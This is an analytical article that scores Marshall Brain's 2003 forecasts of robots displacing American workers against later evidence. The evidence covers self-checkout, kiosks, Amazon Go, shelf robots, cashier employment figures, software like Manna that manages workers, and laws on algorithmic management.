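# How Marshall Brain's automation forecasts have held up since 2003

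## What Brain predicted in 2003, and for when

In 2003, Marshall Brain, an American writer, businessman and teacher, forecast that robots would put half of American workers out of a job by the middle of the century. He had started HowStuffWorks, a website that explains how machines and everyday systems work, as a hobby in 1998, and Discovery Communications bought it for $250 million in 2007, according to *Marshall Brain* (Danaylov, 2015). Brain later taught entrepreneurship to engineering students at North Carolina State University. He died in 2024.

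Brain wrote about technological unemployment, which is joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears for them. People had worried about it long before 2003. Brain's forecasts are unusual because they include specific years and headcounts, and many of those years have now passed.

Brain made his case in three linked essays. *Robotic Nation* begins with his children ordering their meal from a touchscreen at McDonald's one Sunday. He had used a cash machine, an automated petrol pump and self-service checkouts at two shops the same day, and he took all five as early signs of a robotic takeover of work. *Robots in 2015* (2003) is about airline pilots and shop workers, and *Robotic Freedom* (2003) is about what the country should do. The *Robotic Nation FAQ*, a page of answers to readers, adds a few dates. Brain also published *Manna*, a novella in which software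 replaces the managers of a fast-food chain and robots later replace the staff. He seems to have meant the software part seriously, since Techdirt's *How Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2003) reported that he had filed for a patent on a system for managing people and machines in shops and fast food.

Brain's main essay, *Robotic Nation*, was public by 24 July 2003, when Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003) opened a discussion of it that drew more than 1,400 comments. An early copy, which a reader forwarded to a mailing list, contains a forecast for 2008 about ordering kiosks that is missing from the version now on Brain's site. A Slashdot commenter quoted the same forecast that July and disagreed with it.

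### The forecasts in date order

Many of the dates in *Robotic Nation* come from a passage that Brain wrote as a history looking back from the 2050s. Elsewhere he predicts in his own voice, sometimes hedging with "could", as he does for pilots. In the table, a forecast has fallen due, and can be scored, if its stated date had passed by December 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Where | Fallen due? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
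| 2008 | Customers order every fast-food meal from a kiosk or a screen in the table | *Robotic Nation*, early copy | Yes |
| About 2013 | "Growing unemployment that we cannot stop" | *FAQ* | Yes |
| From 2015 at the earliest | Airlines do away with pilots within a few years | *Robotic Nation*, *Robots in 2015* | Yes |
| By 2015 | Every big-box retailer uses automated checkouts, and talking machines guide shoppers | *Robots in 2015* | Yes |
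| About 2016 | Machines can handle nearly every retail transaction; five million retail jobs have gone since 2001 | *Robotic Nation* | Yes |
| 2015 to about 2020 | Shelf-stocking robots put ten million retail workers out of work | *Robots in 2015* | Yes |
| About 2020 | Completely automated shops | *Robotic Freedom* | Yes |
| 2020 | A $500 games machine performs 10 trillion operations a second | *Robotic Nation* | Yes |
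| By about 2023 | "Significant progress" in machine vision | *Robotic Nation* | Yes |
| By 2025 | Robots that see, hear, move and handle objects about as well as people start to leave the laboratory for the market | *Robotic Nation* | Yes |
| 2030 | A humanoid robot costs $10,000 and replaces three employees; fast food goes first | *Robotic Nation* | No |
| 2031 | The first completely robotic fast-food restaurant opens | *Robotic Nation* | No |
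| 2040 | Most restaurants are completely robotic; a $1,000 computer matches the human brain | *Robotic Nation* | No |
| About 2050 | Robots hold over half of American jobs | *Robotic Nation* | No |
| 2055 | Over half the American workforce is unemployed | *Robotic Nation* | No |

So ten of the fifteen can be scored, and the most famous one cannot. Four of those ten are about shops.

Brain's dates do not quite fit together. *Robots in 2015* predicts that big retailers will shed ten million employees by about 2020, while *Robotic Nation* predicts that robots will only begin to replace people "in a significant way" around 2030. The most likely explanation is that Brain had different machines in mind. The shop robots would navigate by radio tags and bar codes on every shelf and product, and would need only a "relatively simple" vision system. He thought nearly all of that technology already existed.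 The humanoid robots of 2030 needed general vision, which did not exist. A delay in machine vision would therefore be no excuse when scoring the retail forecasts.

Brain was also less precise in some places than in others. In *Relax, Wage Slaves* (2003), a newspaper commentary published that October, he predicted that by 2050 robots would take all the jobs in the 2003 economy, whereas in the essay he had predicted half.

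### From faster chips to no jobs

Brain's argument starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles every 18 to 24 months. Over twenty years, computing power grows about 1,000-fold at the slower rate and about 10,000-fold at the faster one. Brain used both factors. He put the human brain at one quadrillion (a thousand trillion) operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that around 2040. By his own figures, the date should have been earlier. He put a 2020 machine at 10 trillion operations a second, which would need a hundredfold gain to match the brain. That is under seven doublings, or ten to thirteen years.

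Brain thought people had kept their jobs in kitchens and hotels and on building sites because computers could not see. A blind robot cannot clean a bathroom or drive a car. He expected faster chips to solve part of the problem and better algorithms the rest. He compared the moment when computers could see to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was followed by supersonic flight only 44 years later.

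Brain thought that once robots could see, their price would lead businesses to adopt them. In his example, a $10,000 humanoid robot in 2030 replaces three people who each work six hours a day, and pays for itself in four months. The arithmetic holds at 2003 wages. Eighteen hours of work a day at the federal minimum of $5.15 an hour costs $92.70, so the owner recovers $10,000 in 108 days, if the restaurant opens every day and the robot needs no power or repairs. The first chain to buy such robots could undercut the others, so the others would have to follow. Brain cited the Model T as a precedent for the speed of adoption. Ford made 10,000 in the first year and was soon selling two million a year. Shops, restaurants, hauliers and builders would have the same financial incentive, so they would all let people go at about the same time.

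The last step in Brain's argument explains why lost jobs would lead to unemployment. He wrote that when the backhoe replaced a hundred men digging with shovels, factories sprang up to make backhoes and hired many of the diggers. Robots would break this pattern because they would assemble and repair other robots, and companies would order them over the web without a salesman. Brain also expected any human assembly work to go to countries such as China and Mexico, and the programming and engineering to go to places like India. That is a different argument, because robots would still create those jobs, but outside the United States. In the *FAQ* he gave a stronger reason, which is that a machine with the powers of a human mind, unlike a plough or a burglar alarm, competes for the new jobs as well as the old ones.

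### The fifty-million sum

To get a total, Brain went through the 2000 census figures by industry. He gave robots nearly every job in construction (6 million), manufacturing (16 million), transport (3 million) and hotels and restaurants (10 million), plus at least 15 million in wholesale and retail:

6 + 16 + 3 + 15 + 10 = 50 million jobs, out of 114 million employees, or 44%.

He called the total conservative and rounded it up to "over half". His calculation keeps the workforce at its size in 2000 and leaves out government workers and the self-employed, since the 114 million are employees of companies.

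The larger problem is that 44% is a share of jobs, not an unemployment rate. If a fraction *f* of the displaced workers find other work, the resulting unemployment is 44% × (1 − *f*). That is 44% if none of them find work, 4.4% if nine in ten do, and 22% if half do, which is a little below the 25% that Brain gives for the worst of the Great Depression. The result depends heavily on *f*, which the census figures don't measure.

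Brain's predictions varied on how severe and lasting the unemployment would be. In the early copy, the robotic future is "twice as bad" as the Depression and permanent. The current text mentions only "the potential for 50% unemployment". In the *FAQ*, he conceded that the economy might invent new jobs for all 50 million workers, though not at once. In *Robotic Freedom*, he guessed that even then each worker would face a year or more of turmoil.

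That milder version implies much lower unemployment. Suppose robots take 50 million jobs over the "decade or two" that Brain mentions, and each displaced worker needs a year to find another. Robots would then account for between 2.5 and 5 million people being out of work at any one time, or about 2% to 4% of the 114 million. That would be a bad labour market, comparable to a recession that lasts for years, but nobody would need the welfare dormitories that Brain describes. His forecast of mass unemployment therefore depends on the stronger claim that most of the new work never appears.

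### The jobless recovery as early proof

Brain cited recent economic news as evidence for his forecast. The American economy had begun to grow again in late 2001, yet by the summer of 2003 employment had fallen by more than a million. According to one article he quoted, job growth was the weakest of any recovery since records began in 1939. Brain thought this was what one should expect when machines permanently eliminate jobs. He wrote that when economists spoke of rising "worker productivity", the term "means 'robots'".

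He seems to have added this evidence after making the forecast. The early copy of the essay has no section on the jobless recovery, and the article he quotes about the labour force shrinking in July must be later than the July discussion on Slashdot. The evidence is also weaker than he made it sound, because he could not identify the cause from slow hiring alone. Another article he quoted in the *FAQ* blamed the export of jobs to low-wage countries such as China, and yet another blamed weak demand.

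To his credit, Brain then made a testable prediction. He conceded that growth might still reverse the rise in unemployment in 2003 and 2004, partly because the government was borrowing $500 billion a year, but he wrote that ten years later growth would no longer be able to reverse it.

His remedy was to pay every citizen $25,000 a year, whether or not they worked, phased in over one or two decades. The money would come from a central account funded by sources such as taxes on very high incomes, a national share fund and advertising on the backs of banknotes.

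### How the premises have fared

Brain was very specific about how powerful a games machine would be in 2020. Sony launched the PlayStation 5 that November at $499, so its published specifications make a fair test. Brain restated the forecast in *Why is this happening?*, a chapter of his 2015 book *The Second Intelligent Species*.

| | Brain in 2003, for 2020 | Brain in 2015, for the same machine | PlayStation 5, 2020 |
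| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations a second | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 10.3 trillion |
| Memory | 1 terabyte | 128 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Storage | 1 to 2 petabytes | 250 terabytes | 825 gigabytes |

Brain's forecast for speed, made seventeen years ahead, was almost exactly right, although Sony's figure is the peak for the graphics chip, which is closer to his forecast than the main processor's would be. His forecasts were too high by a factor of about 60 for memory and more than 1,000 for storage. His 2015 figures are lower because he applied the factor of 1,000 where he had earlier used something close to 10,000. Even those were too high for memory and storage, though he warned in 2015 that disk capacity might lag. The error on memory also counts against his larger argument, because in the *FAQ* he named memory, along with processing power, as what had been holding smart robots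 back.

Machine vision came sooner than Brain expected and took far less computing power. In *Manna*, a university team in 2016 wires together 1,000 games consoles to get 10 quadrillion operations a second, roughly the power of a brain, and only then can it write good vision software. The real turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a product that SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* says began as a games board. Two such cards manage about 3 trillion operations a second, roughly one three-thousandth of the speed of the machine in the novella.

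Brain was right that games hardware would help advance computer vision. He did not foresee the role of millions of labelled images from the web, which systems could use to train themselves, as Carnegie Mellon University described in 2017. He was also slow to notice the change, still writing in *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015) that, except in special situations, no computer could look at a farm scene and pick out the barn, the horse and the man's hat.

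**Humanoid robots.** Humanoids reached the market by 2025, as Brain had predicted, but without anything close to human dexterity. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree announced the R1 at a starting price of $5,900, well below the $10,000 that Brain expected for 2030. But the R1 is a light machine about 1.2 metres tall, and Unitree's advertising showed it running and doing cartwheels rather than cleaning. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, NEO, and told buyers that a human operator could control it remotely for chores it could not yet do on its own. Brain's 2030 forecast remains open.

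Brain's weakest technical premise was that robots lacked only vision. The narrator of *Manna* says that robotic hands with very fine motor control "were easy to create", and within a year of the first cheap vision chip, hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that cook, clean and lay bricks. Computer vision improved enormously after 2012, but no such surge of robots followed, even within ten years. Vision was a real bottleneck, but so was handling objects in a cluttered room, which has turned out to be much harder than Brain supposed.

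### What he changed later

*Manna* exists in two versions, and the one now on Brain's site omits the years given in the older one. In the older version, the managing software starts running on 17 May 2010, and by 2014 nearly every business with many minimum-wage employees is installing something like it. There are no airline pilots by 2015. The vision breakthrough comes in 2016 and the cheap vision chip in 2023, and by 2030 most large retailers are replacing people as fast as they can. The current first chapter gives the software's start date only as "May 17".

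The years in the first chapter are certainly original, because a forum user, giblfiz (2003), in *robotic doom?*, copied that chapter from Brain's site on 31 August 2003 with the years 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014 in it. The years from 2015 on come from an undated repost, so they are a little less certain. These are also dates in a work of fiction, so they deserve less weight than those in the essays.

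The 2015 book changed the order of Brain's predictions more than their dates. He kept about 2030 for humanoid robots that fill jobs and 2040 for a computer equal to the human brain. Truck drivers, who had no particular place in the 2003 order, would now be replaced first, with pilots to follow "soon as well". His new list of jobs at risk came to about 40 million, down from 50 million, and now included three million teachers. He expected the losses "in the near term" but didn't name a year.

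In *Robots in 2015*, Brain asked readers to imagine a shop in 1950 and notice that people still stocked the shelves and manned the tills the same way in 2003, shortly before he expected robots to arrive. He repeated the comparison almost unchanged in 2015, the year he had expected large retail layoffs to begin, writing that shops, restaurants and hotels were still "by and large, untouched by automation today".

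## Self-checkout, ordering kiosks and cashierless stores

On the Sunday that prompted *Robotic Nation*, Brain's family needed a lot of help from employees to order at a McDonald's kiosk. Brain describes a woman in a suit who met them at the door and walked the children through the kiosk's screens. The kiosk accepted only banknotes, so a second employee brought their change with the food, less than two minutes later.

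The kiosk was the last of the five machines Brain used that day, and he expected all of them to spread through retail by about 2016. He was roughly right about their spread but badly wrong about how many jobs they would eliminate.

### The spread of self-checkout

Self-checkout was already past the experimental stage when Brain wrote. According to *Welcome to the machine?*, a Salon article about his essays, the supermarket chain Kroger had installed about 5,000 machines, and Home Depot expected to have them in half its stores by the end of 2003. In shops that had them, the machines handled 15% to 40% of transactions and 12% to 30% of sales by value, which suggests that customers mostly used them for small purchases.

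The supermarket chains Albertsons and Big Y began removing self-checkout machines in 2011, as did Costco in 2013. The worldwide total still grew. The State Library of Queensland gives 191,000 terminals in 2013 and a projection of 325,000 by 2019. In the United States, the food retailers' association FMI put self-checkout at 23% of its members' transactions in 2019 and 29% in 2020, when shoppers were keeping their distance from cashiers. Those shares are within the 2003 range for shops that had the machines, so self-checkout seems to have grown mainly because more shops installed it, and much less because a larger share of each shop's customers used it.

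Brain forecast that every big-box retailer would use automated checkouts by 2015. This was wrong at the time, since Costco had just removed its own, but it was nearly true a few years later. He also forecast that machines would be able to handle nearly every transaction in 2016. They technically could, but cashiers still handled most transactions.

It is also unclear how freely customers chose the machines. In a 2003 survey cited by Salon, 80% of shoppers said they would use one. But the United Food and Commercial Workers, the main supermarket union, claimed that shops deliberately understaffed the ordinary tills. The union was making the same complaint in Canada more than twenty years later. It also reported that some companies restrict cashiers to cash sales and require them to send customers to the machines (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2026). The union has an obvious interest here,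 but if it is right, the usage figures overstate how much people like self-checkout.

### Why the machines still need staff

At self-checkout, customers scan and usually bag their own items. One employee typically watches about four machines, so in theory the store pays one wage instead of four. The employee clears errors, checks ages for alcohol and tobacco, and looks out for theft.

Greg Buzek, a consultant who advised retailers on buying the machines, told Salon that they paid for themselves in about a year. He also said that Kroger had not displaced any workers, because it had moved them to the deli, cake and fresh food counters. Both claims could be true if Kroger would otherwise have hired extra people for those counters. Buzek had a business reason to say no one was displaced, but the union also conceded that none of its members had yet been laid off because of the machines.

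To find out why, Christopher Andrews interviewed fifteen managers and the local union president for *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, and watched staff and customers for several months. He studied seven stores of a chain in the northeastern United States, which he calls SuperFood, that had about 200 stores and 30,000 employees. He also found that national supermarket employment between 1990 and 2012 fell during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008 but then rose again, which would be surprising if machines were steadily replacing cashiers.

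The managers gave him several reasons:

- **They were short of people.** Starting pay was $6.60 an hour, while nearby burger chains paid nine or ten dollars. One manager said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could.
- **Customers stole.** A shopper could weigh shrimp at $10.99 a pound and key in the code for bananas at 79 cents. Others scanned everything and left without paying.
- **The machines broke down.** One store had about one out of order every day. Retail analysts had found in 2006 that customers needed help one time in three.
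- **Head office set a ceiling.** It wanted no more than about 17% or 18% of business to go through self-checkout, because it thought personal service kept customers loyal.
- **The union contract forbade layoffs** caused by new checkout systems.

The absence of layoffs, on which both Buzek and the union relied, is weak evidence that no jobs were lost. One manager said he got his savings by not replacing cashiers who left. When someone working twenty hours a week quit, he cut those hours without laying anyone off. High turnover makes this easy. In *Cashiers*, a page in its careers guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 521,000 openings a year to replace people who leave the occupation, or about one for every six of its 3.1 million jobs. If employers left half of those openings unfilled, the number of cashiers would fall by about 8% a year without any layoffs.

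Andrews also studied only one unionised chain, and its managers had reason to play down any cuts. But in interviews for Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self checkout*, many shop workers blamed the machines for their struggle to get enough hours, and one retail manager said, "You've eliminated four jobs". They could see what happened in their own store, but not whether the company hired elsewhere. For *The End of Work or Overworked?*, Andrews (2018) drew on 22 interviews, this time including ordinary employees, and concluded that labour costs, computer errors, theft and poorer service offset the efficiency gains.

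### Theft and the retreat of the 2020s

Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, has produced some of the best figures on theft. In 2018 he estimated that a store handling 55% to 60% of its transactions through self-checkout could expect 31% higher stock losses. In 2022 he surveyed retailers in several countries, and their answers implied that self-checkout accounted for as much as 23% of unexplained losses. Both figures are estimates, since retailers rarely know how a missing item left the shop, and both include honest mistakes as well as theft.

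Several retailers then cut back on self-checkout. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed the machines from nearly all of its 28 stores in late 2023. In 2024 Dollar General took self-checkout out of about 12,000 American shops, and Target limited it to ten items in most of its stores. Most large American grocers, however, kept their machines.

A California bill to set staffing levels for self-checkout failed in 2024, but Long Beach passed its own ordinance in 2025. Large food and drug stores there must have one employee for every three self-checkout machines, keep at least one ordinary till open, and limit self-checkout to 15 items. A store with twelve machines needs four attendants, compared with three at the usual ratio of one attendant to four machines.

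Brain expected price competition to force every retailer to automate, but that happens only if automation lowers a shop's total costs. He counted the savings on wages but not the losses from theft, which at Dollar General were evidently large enough to make cashiers cheaper.

### Ordering kiosks

The kiosk that Brain's children used was part of a trial at 55 McDonald's restaurants. A spokesman for Kinetics, which made the kiosks, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon* that some of the restaurants had needed more kitchen staff because customers were ordering faster. This was a manufacturer's claim about its own product, but McDonald's later said something similar about kiosks.

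The trial did not lead to a national launch, and Brain's early forecast that kiosks or table screens would take every fast-food order by 2008 failed. McDonald's announced a national programme of kiosks and table service only in November 2016. In June 2018 its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, said it was converting about 1,000 American restaurants a quarter. Kiosks were normal in its American restaurants by the early 2020s, but they could not take every order because most of the chain's American sales go through the drive-through.

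People disagreed about how kiosks affected restaurant workers. Ed Rensi, a former head of McDonald's in the United States, wrote in 2016 that the campaign for a $15 minimum wage was pushing restaurants to replace workers with kiosks. In 2017 McDonald's responded to such claims by saying that kiosks were "not a labor replacement" and that staff would move to jobs such as greeting customers and carrying food to tables. Easterbrook said that customers tended to order more when they spent longer at a screen, which gives a restaurant a reason to install kiosks even if it saves nothing on wages. R.J. Hottovy, an analyst at the data company Placer.ai, told CNN in 2024 that restaurants often moved the labour they saved to mobile and delivery orders.

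The employment figures partly support McDonald's. Brain counted 3.5 million fast-food jobs in 2003 and expected many of them to go to kiosks. In May 2025 there were 3.85 million fast food and counter workers and another 640,000 fast-food cooks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The comparison is loose because the Bureau's category includes counter staff in cafeterias and coffee shops. The category also combines people who take orders with people who assemble them, so the figures don't show how many workers moved from the counter to the kitchen. They would still reveal a large loss of jobs if there had been one.

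### Amazon's shops without tills

Amazon went further than self-checkout and removed the checkout altogether. It opened its first Amazon Go shop to the public in Seattle in January 2018, using a system called Just Walk Out:

1. The shopper opens a gate with a code from a phone app or with a bank card, so the system has an account to charge.
2. Cameras in the ceiling follow the shopper around the shop. Amazon says that they track people without facial recognition.
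3. When the shopper picks something up, software compares the camera images with readings from weight sensors in the shelf. It works out which product has moved and who has it, and adds the product to a virtual basket. If the shopper puts it back, the software takes it off.
4. When the shopper leaves, the system charges the account and sends a receipt, sometimes hours later.

The third step is the difficult one because two people may reach for the same shelf at once, or someone may put a yoghurt back among the sandwiches.

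Amazon used people to deal with some of these cases. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that around 1,000 people in India worked on the system and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales, against Amazon's target of 50. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the reviewers mainly labeled video to train the software and confirmed purchases in only a small minority of visits. Neither side published data that would settle the number. If The Information was right, a good part of the cashier's work still existed in 2022 but had moved to India, as Brain had expected programming to do.

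In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering opening as many as 3,000 Go shops by 2021. Amazon never had many more than 30 open at once. It also put the cashierless system into some of its larger Fresh supermarkets, but in 2024 it announced that it would replace the system there with trolleys that scan goods as customers add them. In January 2026 Amazon said that it would close all its remaining Go and Fresh shops and turn some of them into branches of Whole Foods, its conventional supermarket chain.

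Selling the system to other companies went better. By then Just Walk Out was running in more than 360 of their shops in five countries, many in stadiums, airports, hospitals and universities. These are small shops with sudden queues, where customers may leave rather than wait, so removing the till is worth more there than in a supermarket. But Grabango, a competitor that had focused on supermarkets and convenience stores, shut down in October 2024.

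Brain predicted completely automated shops by about 2020. Amazon's Go shops came closest, but they still employed people to stock shelves, help customers and check their ages.

### Shelf-stocking robots

Brain expected shelf-stocking robots to arrive from 2015 and to take many more retail jobs than self-checkout tills would. He pictured them moving goods from the back of the store to the shelves 24 hours a day, and thought any chain without them would go out of business.

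Brain was still confident in 2005. In *Incredible economic incentive to deploy RFID*, a post on his Robotic Nation blog, he quoted an estimate that the radio tags the robots would rely on could save Wal-Mart $8.35 billion a year, about $6.7 billion (80%) of it from no longer paying people to scan bar codes. He thought the tags alone would put several million retail workers out of a job, and that the robots would bring the total to ten million. Radio tags did become common on clothing. But a tag costs several cents, which is a lot to add to the price of a tin of beans, and supermarkets went on scanning bar codes.

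The robots that reached American shops mostly inspected shelves rather than stocking them. In about 500 stores, Walmart tried Bossa Nova robots that rolled along the aisles and photographed gaps and wrong prices. It ended the contract in 2020, reportedly after finding that employees could do the job about as well. In Japan, the convenience chain FamilyMart began in 2022 to install robots that restock drinks from behind the fridge, a narrow task that involves a limited range of shapes. No large American retailer generally used robots to stock its shelves by 2020, so this forecast was wrong even about whether the robots would be in use.

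The number of human shelf-stockers grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.7 million stock clerks and order fillers in May 2006 (*Occupational Employment and Wages 2006*) and 2.8 million "stockers and order fillers" in May 2025 (*Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*, 2026). The Bureau redefined the occupation between those dates, and the category includes people who pack online orders in warehouses, so the increase within shops was probably smaller.

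### What happened to the jobs

All the cashier figures in the table below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey. The 2003 figure is from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*, and the 2013 figure is from Watson (2014), in *BLS Statistics By Occupation*. The retail row uses the monthly survey of employers. The last row covers restaurants and canteens of every kind, because the Bureau has changed its fast-food categories too much for a clean comparison with 2003.

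| Jobs in the United States, millions | 2003 | 2013 | 2019 | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 3.46 | 3.3 | 3.60 | 3.09 (May 2025) |
| All retail trade | about 15 | about 15 | 15.55 | 15.48 (November 2026) |
| Food preparation and serving | about 10 | nearly 12 | about 13.5 | 13.68 (May 2025) |

Brain's figure of five million lost jobs was never plausible for tills and kiosks alone, because the United States had only 3.46 million cashiers in 2003. Retail employment was 15.74 million in December 2017, just after his fifteen-year forecast period ended, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Retail Trade* (2026). If machines had eliminated five million jobs by then, shops must have created more than five million others. Brain also forecast that ten million retail workers would be displaced by about 2020, which would have left around five million unless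 shops found other work for them. The Bureau counted 15.48 million retail employees in November 2026, almost the same as in May 2019.

Retail employment has stayed flat while total employment grew, so retail's share of jobs has fallen. If retail had kept pace with other jobs since 2013, it would now employ roughly two million more people. That gap reflects everything that has reduced the need for shop workers, including online shopping and better stock control.

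The effect of self-service should be easiest to see in the number of cashiers. That number rose slightly between 2003 and 2019, while self-checkout was spreading, and then fell by about 500,000, or 14%, by 2025. Based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, there were about 24.5 cashiers for every 1,000 jobs in 2019 and just under 20 in 2025. At the 2019 ratio, there would have been about 700,000 more cashiers in 2025.

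It is hard to tell how much of this was due to self-checkout, because online orders don't need cashiers either. Online sales rose from under 2% of American retail sales in 2003 to about 11% in 2019 and 16% in 2025, with a jump in 2020 when the pandemic closed shops. The Christian Science Monitor had quoted an analyst, Andrew Efstathiou, who thought the move online would affect retail jobs even more than automation at the counter. The Bureau projects a further 6% fall in cashiers by 2035, which it attributes to both online sales and automation without estimating the effect of each.

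Broken down by type of shop, the decline in cashiers looks more like the effect of online shopping than of self-checkout. Food and drink shops had about 940,000 cashiers in 2019 and about 930,000 in 2025, going by the Bureau's rounded percentages. General merchandise shops, which include Walmart, Target and the dollar stores, went from about 765,000 to about 500,000, which is roughly half of the whole decline. Supermarkets were among the heaviest users of self-checkout and have lost less of their trade to the internet than most shops. But Walmart and Target were also adding self-checkout machines in those years, and some employers may have given their cashiers broader duties and a new job title. The Bureau also revised its retail categories in this period, so the comparison is only approximate.

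Shops struggled to hire during the pandemic in 2021 and 2022, so some machines probably did work that nobody had applied to do. The fall is also hard to date closely from the occupational survey, because each year's estimate pools responses from three years and the Bureau has changed its method since 2019. The survey counts people rather than hours, and someone who watches self-checkout machines all day may still count as a cashier, so it would miss much of what workers complained about in the Brookings interviews.

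Even if self-service caused the entire gap of 700,000 cashiers, that would be about a seventh of the losses Brain expected by 2016, and it would have come nine years late.

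## Software that manages workers, and vehicles that drive themselves

In *Manna*, managers lose their jobs before cashiers or cooks do. A fast-food chain called Burger-G installs a PC in one restaurant, and within about two years its software has replaced more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers. Machines replace the rest of the staff and start driving taxis and lorries only after cheap machine vision arrives, more than a decade later.

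The first half of that story describes what is now called algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, instruct, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Brain was right about much of what the software would do, but it mostly has not replaced human managers.

### How Manna runs a restaurant

Brain describes the first version step by step:

1. The software reads the tills and the time clock. From the number of customers it predicts when the bins will fill and the toilets will need cleaning, and it knows who is on shift. Customers can also press help buttons around the restaurant.
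2. It keeps a list of hundreds of tasks and gives each one to a single employee.
3. A synthesised voice in the employee's headset gives one small step at a time, such as putting out the wet-floor cone or fetching the mop. The employee says "OK" and hears the next step.
4. When the job is finished, the software may send a second employee to inspect it.

Version 2.0 of the software phones employees to remind them of their shifts and calls in replacements, and version 3.0 fires staff. Version 4.0 compares each task with an industry average. It tells an employee who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds to clean a restroom that the average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and anyone who is consistently slow loses the job. Finally, Brain has the systems share performance records, so a worker fired by one employer can hardly get hired by another.

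Burger-G saves nearly $100 million a year on managers, or about $33,000 for each one, and another $150 million from better staffing and faster work. An employer could get the second saving, which is 60% of the total, while keeping its managers, and this is roughly what real employers did.

Techdirt reported that Brain had applied for a patent on a system of this kind, but warehouses were already using voice headsets that sent a worker to a shelf, had them read back a code to prove they were there, and told them how many items to take. Vocollect, a maker of these systems, later patented a version for managing workers. The patent, *Systems and methods for worker resource management* (Raj, Mittal and colleagues, 2021), describes a dialogue between the user and a voice-directed terminal. Brain's contribution was to move the idea into restaurants and shops and give the software a manager's authority.

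### Which parts of Manna exist

Amazon's warehouses come closest to Manna in how they time and dismiss workers. Workers scan each item they handle, which lets the software calculate their rate and log the gaps as "time off task". In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system. Even so, the system is very close to version 4.0 of Manna, and it was running by 2017.

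Fast food now has similar software for delivery drivers. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers for a Domino's in Texas. An app from Drivosity scores each trip from 0 to 100 on speed, braking, acceleration and cornering, and the store displays the results on a leaderboard. Kearney said managers write up anyone who scores below 85, and that the driver eventually gets locked out of the Domino's system. Drivosity also sells a feature that times how fast employees walk between the shop and the car. Manna timed walking too, in the supercentre where the narrator's friend worked. Kearney's account covers one store, and neither company responded to Waite. People still do some of the disciplining in that store, since Kearney has to write up other drivers.

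Burger King's "Patty" sounds the most like Manna because it is a voice in a headset. In February 2026 the chain was testing it in 500 American restaurants, according to *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through* (Durbin, 2026). Patty warns the manager when the drinks machine runs low. It also passes on complaints from customers who scan a code to report a dirty bathroom, much as Brain's help buttons did. But employees mostly ask Patty questions, such as how to make a menu item, whereas Manna gave workers orders.

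Patty can also detect whether employees say "please" and "thank you". Burger King told Durbin that this was for coaching and "not about scoring individuals". Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, described a system called Riley at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen that does score individuals. It uses audio and video to record how often each employee offers a larger size. Todd, VanBuskirk and colleagues (2019) sought to patent a way of ranking shop workers who wear headsets against one another by how well they answer questions.

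Scheduling like Manna's has been ordinary for years. Software that forecasts customer numbers and sets shifts to match was common in American chains by the early 2010s, and some retailers kept workers on call for shifts that might not happen. Several dropped the practice after New York's attorney general questioned them in 2015. Uber matches drivers to demand by raising fares when demand is high. Drivers can ignore the higher fares, but Uber can deactivate their accounts over poor ratings or a complaint.

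Two parts of Manna have no close counterpart. No large restaurant chain directs its staff through every step of every task. No general system passes records of workers' speed and punctuality from one employer to the next, though narrow versions exist. American haulage firms have long used a commercial database of drivers' job histories, which can include why a driver left. Since 2021, Uber and Lyft have shared the names of drivers they removed for the most serious assaults. Without a shared record, a slow worker can leave and start again elsewhere, and Brain's software loses most of its power over pay.

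The best figures on how widely firms use software to manage workers come from a 2025 OECD survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, which questioned managers at more than 6,000 firms. It found that 90% of the American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Managers generally thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that it was unclear who was accountable or that they couldn't follow the software's logic.

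In the dated text of *Manna*, nearly every business with many minimum-wage workers was installing such software by 2014, and the software eventually managed about half of American workers. The 90% figure appears to match, but it includes firms that use software only to set shifts. The survey also asked managers, who may see less of the harm than workers do. In UC Riverside's *AI Workplace Surveillance*, logistics workers in California reported stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline.

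### Legal limits

In Brain's novella no law stands in the software's way. By December 2026 there were several, though most protected particular groups of workers:

- **European Union.** Data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to suspend or dismiss an app-based worker, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
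- **California.** Since 2022 large warehouses have had to disclose their quotas, and a quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed that it had fixed quotas.
- **New York City.** Since 2021 large fast-food chains have needed a good reason to dismiss an employee after a short probation.
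- **Seattle.** Since 2025 app companies have generally had to give workers notice and a chance to challenge a deactivation.

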